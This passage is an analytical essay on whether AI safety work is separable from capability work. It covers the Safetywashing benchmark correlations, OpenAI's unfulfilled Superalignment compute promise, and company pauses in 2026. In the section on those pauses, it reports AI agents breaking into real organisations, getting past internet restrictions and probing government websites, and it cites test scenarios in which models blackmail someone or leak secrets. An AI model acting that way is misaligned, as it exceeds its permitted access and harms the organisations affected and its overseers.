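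Work by safety researchers helped to make ChatGPT, which set off the commercial race. ChatGPT also helped to change Bengio's mind about timelines, and it was released between the two surveys of American local officials, the second of which found much stronger support for regulation. ChatGPT quite possibly did more than any published forecast to make people take AI safety seriously, while also making the problem more urgent.

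In his 2023 essay *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano defended research on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). He argued that the method was simple enough that others would soon have adopted it anyway. He also argued that holding it back would have hidden what language models could already do, so people would have underestimated them for longer and then faced a more sudden change. ChatGPT's effect on public opinion gives this some support. But if earlier products mainly persuade companies to spend more, people get an earlier warning but have less time to act on it, and Christiano doesn't show which effect is larger.

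### Measuring whether safety benchmarks track capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) wanted to classify safety research by its results instead of the researchers' intentions. Several of them worked at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Their paper, *Safetywashing*, is named for the practice of presenting ordinary capability gains as safety progress, and they tested how easily companies could do this with the safety benchmarks of the time.

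They began with the scores of dozens of language models on 12 capability benchmarks in subjects such as maths, medicine and common sense. Models that did well on one benchmark usually did well on the others. They used principal component analysis, a standard technique, to combine the 12 scores into a single capability score, which captured about 71% of the variation among 26 chat models. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and measured how closely the two rankings agreed.

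For $n$ models without ties, the measure of agreement, Spearman's correlation, is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

where $d$ is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. Four of them are out by one place, so $\sum d^2 = 4$ and $\rho = 0.8$, or 80%. Identical rankings would give 100%, and exactly opposite ones −100%.

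| Benchmark | A good score means that the model | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups of people alike | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists tricks meant to get forbidden help | −31.4% |
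| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, pairs of ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 68%. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely measured capability. One benchmark, QuALITY, has been used for both safety and capability work. Researchers used it in experiments on how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do, and the Forecasting Research Institute used it in its tournament as a test of AI progress.

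How researchers calculate a score can matter as much as what it is meant to measure. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and always gives 90% confidence, while another is right 60% of the time and always gives 60%. Both are perfectly calibrated. But the Brier score, a common penalty for bad probabilities, would be $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$ for the first and $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$ for the second, because it also rewards accuracy. In the study, the correlation with accuracy was 95.5% for the Brier score and only 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

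The argument is that safety researchers should spend less time on problems that go away as models get larger, and more on those that persist or get worse. On these figures, the problems that get worse are flattery of the user and knowledge of biological weapons. A property that correlates highly with capability can still be important, and people should want truthful models even if capable ones tend to be truthful.

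The method has weaknesses too. The richest companies may build the most capable models and also do the most safety training, so the two rankings would agree even if capability did nothing for safety. The sample was also small, at 26 models. The correlation for Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard, was 62%, but even if the models were independent, the true value could easily be anywhere between about 30% and 80%. Many of the models came from the same families, so the real uncertainty is larger.

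Ren and colleagues recognised that a researcher can avoid the problem by testing a safety method on one fixed model, but they doubted that researchers would keep doing this once a benchmark became popular. They also called alignment theory a counterproductive guide to safety research. Their correlations don't establish that, because theorists can be right to worry about a problem that existing benchmarks measure badly.

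### What later studies found

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety, and checked whether benchmarks meant to measure the same thing rank models in the same order. Safety benchmarks often didn't, so quite different models might score best on two tests with the same label. Capability benchmarks had the opposite problem, since tests of "reasoning" agreed with tests of "knowledge" about as well as they agreed with each other.

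Scores on BBQ-accuracy, a popular bias test, correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. Desai and colleagues note that it is often the only bias benchmark companies report when they release a model. A more capable model could therefore appear less biased in the company's announcement even if nobody had worked on reducing bias.

In Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, five independent researchers looked at AI agents and found a cruder problem. A test called R-Judge asks a model to read records of agents' behaviour and pick out the unsafe ones. Its headline score, $F_1$, combines the share of unsafe records the model catches with the share of its accusations that are correct. About 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" catches all of them and is right 52.7% of the time, which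 gives

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.527 \times 1}{0.527 + 1} \approx 0.69$$

That beat five of the 21 real models, even though the program hadn't read anything.

The link with capability also depended on which part of the test was scored. $F_1$ correlated strongly with a model's general knowledge (76%), but the ability to leave harmless records alone correlated only weakly with it (16%). In fictional scenarios where a model could blackmail someone or leak secrets, models with more knowledge tended to show less restraint (a correlation of −44%).

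Wang and colleagues are unusually open about how fragile such results are. With seven models, they found a correlation of −64% between two kinds of safety and thought it showed a trade-off, but the correlation was 2% with 18 models. The figure for blackmail, which comes from 21 models, and the smaller correlations in *Safetywashing* may be fragile too.

These studies suggest that how separate safety research is from capability research depends on the behaviour being studied. In 2024, resistance to jailbreaks looked fairly separate, but answering questions truthfully didn't. An official who hears that a new model is a company's safest yet should ask which behaviour improved, and whether making the model larger would have improved it anyway.

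Even when capability improves safety, total risk can rise. Suppose a new model is 10% less likely to misbehave, but its greater ability makes each failure 20% more harmful. The expected harm is then $0.9 \times 1.2 = 1.08$ times the old level. A method that made the existing model only 5% less likely to misbehave would reduce expected harm, though it would look less impressive on a benchmark.

### Superalignment's fifth of the computing power

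A company that takes its own forecasts seriously should commit resources to preparing for what they predict. OpenAI appeared to do so in July 2023, when it announced a team called Superalignment, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The announcement began by saying that superintelligence seemed far off but could arrive within the decade, and that nobody knew how to control it. OpenAI gave the team four years to solve the main technical problems and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then.

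This is the clearest case of a company giving a forecast as its reason for putting resources into safety. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had already been released, so the forecast wasn't the only new evidence, but no incident had forced OpenAI to act.

The promise was smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the computing power that OpenAI had already secured. If that came to 100 units a year and the company doubled its total every year, OpenAI would have 1,500 units over four years. The team, with 20 units a year, would have 80, or about 5%.

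The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members into other groups. Leike wrote on X that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and never gave it anything close to 20%.

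Leike had just resigned over the company's priorities, so he wasn't a neutral witness, but Fortune's sources gave a similar account. OpenAI's leaders may well have believed the forecast throughout. But a safety team preparing for superintelligence some years away has a harder time arguing for chips than a product team with customers waiting now. The forecast was enough to persuade the company to make the promise, but the team needed something stronger, such as a contract or a separate budget, to hold the company to it.

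Superalignment did produce research, and one of its main experiments shows how hard it is to keep safety and capability apart. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) asked whether people could supervise an AI system more capable than they are. Since no such system existed, the researchers used a model about as capable as GPT-2 to supervise GPT-4, and measured how much of the difference between them GPT-4 recovered:

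$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{supervised score} - \text{weak score}}{\text{strong score} - \text{weak score}}$$

If the weak model scored 60%, GPT-4 trained on correct answers scored 90%, and GPT-4 trained on the weak model's answers scored 84%, the share recovered would be 80%. On language tasks, the best method recovered nearly 80%. The experiment needed a leading model, in line with Anthropic's argument. But the method raised scores on ordinary tasks, so a company could also use it to get more work out of its models with less human labelling.

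### What came before the slowdowns of 2026

In 2026 companies gave up much more than Superalignment had asked for, at least for short periods. Most of those decisions followed an incident.

| Decision | What came just before it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's two-week pause in one kind of training, August | The breach of Hugging Face |
| OpenAI's special rules for Astra, August | An assessment that Astra might be Critical |
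| Anthropic's pause in some training, August | Breaches by its own models |
| OpenAI's pause in training its most capable models, September | An agent that got round internet restrictions |
| Amodei's essay calling for a slower pace, September | Breaches, and faster AI research at the companies |

Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had stopped using some of its riskier training environments for several weeks and had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. Reports differ about which incident led to OpenAI's September pause. The Press Trust of India linked it to an agent that got past internet restrictions on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the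 summer.

Amodei's essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, is the hardest to classify. He wrote that AI systems were starting to help build their successors across the industry, which describes the present but clearly implies a forecast. He asked companies to let outside evaluators work inside them, to coordinate on how fast they advance, and to support cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the first, which it could do alone. He had believed in rapid progress since at least 2018, when he helped publish the computing trend, so the forecast by itself can't explain why he called for a slower pace in September 2026.

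Forecasts can still be useful inside companies, since staff who had heard them may have taken the July breach more seriously. The assessment of Astra was also partly a forecast, since it concerned what the model might be able to do in other people's hands. But incidents got expensive work stopped within weeks, while a forecast backed by a famous scientist had failed to get Superalignment its chips.

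Companies can act on an incident more easily than on a forecast. After a breach, managers know which systems to turn off, and the company risks lawsuits and embarrassment if they don't. Managers can't tell from a forecast of superintelligence within the decade what they should turn off. But a pause prompted by a particular failure may end once engineers have fixed it, even if the forecast that worried people hasn't changed.

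### Using AI to do safety research

Superalignment's long-term plan was to build an AI system about as good at safety research as a person, and then run many copies of it. Capability research and safety research would then no longer compete, because each more capable model would also be better at safety research. This is the strongest reason a safety-minded person could have for wanting AI to improve quickly, and it has become more plausible as AI does more of the companies' ordinary research.

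Whether it works depends on which research AI can do. Current models are best at tasks whose results are easy to check, such as making a program run faster. Much safety research is harder to check. If a test finds no deception, the model may be honest or the test may be poor. Designing evaluations is typical safety work, and models failed at it in METR's test.

Suppose that 80% of capability research and 40% of safety research consists of easily checked tasks, and that AI does those tasks ten times as fast as people while the rest takes as long as before. The overall speed-ups are

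$$\frac{1}{0.2 + 0.8/10} \approx 3.6 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{0.6 + 0.4/10} \approx 1.6$$

Both fields benefit, but the speed of capability research relative to safety research has more than doubled. A company that gave both fields equal access to its best models would let safety fall behind. To keep the old balance, it would need about 2.3 times as many safety researchers, or it would need to find ways to make more safety work easy to check.

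The shares in this example are guesses, but companies could measure the real ones. They already record how long tasks take and how often their models succeed, so they could publish the results separately for safety and capability work. Legislators would learn more about whether safety is keeping up from that comparison than from another estimate of when superintelligence will arrive. The comparison would also test the companies' claim that they need to build the most capable models to make them safe.
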